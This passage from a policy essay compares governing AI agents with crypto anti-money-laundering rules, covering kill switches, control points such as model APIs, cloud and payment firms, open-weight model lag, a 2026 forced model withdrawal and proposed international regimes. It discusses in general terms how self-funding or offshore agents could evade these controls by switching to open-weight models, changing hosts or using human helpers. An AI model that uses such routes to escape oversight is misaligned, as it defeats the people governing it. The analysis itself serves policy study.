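Marino and Juels suggest building kill switches into the contracts that agents create. As with crypto's emergency keys, whoever holds the switch may look like a controller. Lawmakers who want kill switches should therefore say that holding one does not by itself create new liability.

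### Which businesses could stop an agent?

The test from Huione's survival was whether a substitute is ready when a business cuts somebody off. Applied to agents, it gives different answers for each kind:

| Control point | Offshore provider | Agent run at home | Self-funding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer's interface | Strong, until the firm switches to an open-weight model | None | Strong, until it switches to an open-weight model |
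| Cloud and hosting firms | Strong, though it can change hosts | None, unless the user rents a server | Strong, because it must keep buying computing |
| Payment firms and stablecoin issuers | Strong if it charges its customers | Only if the agent spends money | Strong if it holds coins that an issuer can freeze |
| App stores | Useful against casual customers | None | None |
| Large websites | Can refuse the agent on their own pages | The same | The same |

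Few of the rules reach agents that people run at home, so their column in the table is nearly empty. The rules that remain apply to the website or office that the agent contacts. A launderer has to go through an exchange to get spendable money, so an exchange's checks can protect people who have never heard of it. But if the city of Lyon refuses fake complaints on its own form, it protects only itself, and every other city has to set up its own check.

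Exchanges are not a perfect control point either. Marino and Juels list weakly supervised exchanges, mixers and direct spending of stablecoins as ways around them. But these usually take money or time, or expose the launderer to robbery. Switching from a commercial model to an open one may take very little money or time.

How little depends on how far open-weight models lag, and recent estimates put it at months:

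| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Time for open models to reach earlier frontier scores | 93 days for the best open model, 177 for the best American one |
| UK's AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
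| Barry for Epoch AI, 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

The general figures come from the research group Epoch AI, Mozilla, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Of the two cyber estimates, Semafor reported the British institute's, and the other comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The longer lag in cyber capabilities is good news for control, since hacking is one of the misuses that governments fear most. Mozilla's figure means that when the best closed model can finish a ten-hour task half the time, the best open model can do the same for a task of just under six hours.

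A few companies still make the most capable models. Mozilla found that on 1 September the four best models on one widely used index were all closed and the next four were all open. A government that could influence three or four companies would therefore influence every frontier model, and there are far fewer of these companies than there are crypto exchanges. But last year's open models are good enough for most nuisance and fraud, such as fake complaints, and no one can recall the copies.

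Chips are scarcer than models because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Controlling chips is a good way to stop somebody from building a large data centre but a poor way to govern agents, which can run on rented servers or on hardware that people already own.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A state can force a developer within its borders to withdraw a model, as the United States did in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump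 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The department did not need a new law, much as FinCEN did not need one to apply its rules to bitcoin exchangers in 2013. It acted on a company with American offices and staff, whose customers used the models through its own servers. Every agent built on those two models, including any run by an offshore provider, had to switch models or stop. Few crypto regulators have had that much power over firms abroad.

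The episode shows much less about foreign or self-run systems. The Commerce Department could not have withdrawn a model whose weights were already on thousands of computers, or ordered a Chinese developer to take one down. The episode also didn't test whether users would move to open models if the best closed ones disappeared for good. The withdrawal lasted only 19 days, while the best open model trails the best closed one by 93 days, and most users could have switched to another American company's model in the meantime.

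According to Mozilla, Washington also debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not have reached the strongest ones. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is nearly three months behind the best open model overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### Checks by cloud providers

Since agents need computing power, some researchers would make cloud companies check their customers as banks do. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) to give governments warning of new frontier models and to close loopholes in export controls. They wanted a threshold so that ordinary customers would be unaffected. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule with a similar purpose that would require American cloud firms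 to identify their foreign customers and report some who train large models.

A threshold designed for training would not cover an agent. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, while the agent in the earlier example costs a dollar an hour. A threshold low enough to include that agent would also cover nearly every small business with a website. At less cost, cloud firms could keep a verified name for every customer who rents the hardware for running large models and, as Qu and colleagues suggest, look more closely at accounts that software opens and pays for in crypto. This monitoring would catch a careless self-funding agent but miss one with a human helper.

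Cloud checks also have a sunrise problem. If American and European firms require customers' names and others don't, the users who most want to avoid the check will rent servers from the others. They would lose some speed and convenience, but an agent's work rarely depends on the fastest server.

### Would a FATF for AI have any force?

The best-known proposal comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues. It would create an International AI Organization that, like the FATF, evaluates countries instead of firms. The organization would certify a country if its regulator holds developers to minimum standards. Other countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling specialised chips to those countries. The proposal also draws on aviation, where the United States does not let foreign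 airlines add US routes if their home regulator fails international standards.

The aviation penalty works because an aeroplane has to land, while the FATF's works because foreign banks respond to a grey-listing by adding checks or closing accounts. The banks do this because their own governments could fine them for handling dirty money, and a small country's business is rarely worth the risk.

The import ban lacks that mechanism. Governments would have to impose it themselves, at a cost to their own shops and factories, and customs officers cannot tell whether a shirt's designer used an uncertified chatbot. AI has also spread into so many firms since 2023 that the ban would cover a large part of world trade, and no government would threaten that over a few badly supervised agent providers.

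Refusing to sell chips is more credible, because few companies make them and the United States already restricts sales. It would hurt a country that wants its own data centres. But the country that shelters an offshore agent provider may be a small island whose firms rent all their computing from abroad, and the refusal would have little effect on it.

Later work on enforcement has also concentrated on large-scale computing. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, including satellite images, inspections and chips that report their location. These methods could help police an agreement about frontier models, but they would not reveal that a firm was letting anonymous customers send thousands of messages.

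If a country were listed for weak rules on agents, the closest equivalent to a bank's reaction would be for model developers, cloud companies and payment firms to refuse to serve its providers, or at least to ask them for more information. A refusal would deprive a provider of its model, servers and income without a treaty. Developers and cloud companies have little reason to do this at present, because nobody fines them for what a customer's agents do. Banks took the FATF's list seriously because they already had duties at home. A list for agents would need similar national duties behind it, so those duties matter more than the list.

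Even then the penalty would be milder than when a country's banks lose their dollar accounts, which have no good replacement. A country cut off from the leading closed models could use open ones that are three or four months behind. Developers might also overreact, as banks do, and shut out hospitals and universities along with the offshore firms. Some of them would switch permanently to open models, and the developers would no longer see what those users do.

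The most recent proposal is from Britain, whose Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 is a sensible place to start. Its request in 2018 led the FATF to extend Recommendation 15 to crypto within three months. The G20 also includes the United States and China, whose companies make the best closed and open models, and no scheme would achieve much without both. But the FATF already had evaluators, lists and banks that heeded those lists, and the Compact would have none of these at first. One of the Compact's four subjects, independent checks, could grow into something like mutual evaluation, but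 none of the four is a penalty.

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order suited crypto, where the FATF's standard preceded most national laws and banks were already in place to enforce it. For AI, it would be better to reverse the order, at least in part. If a few large countries first made their own model developers and cloud companies responsible for checking the agent providers they serve, firms would already be in place to carry out a later agreement. The G20 could ask for those duties directly, and the countries where the largest developers and cloud companies are based could cover much of the market.
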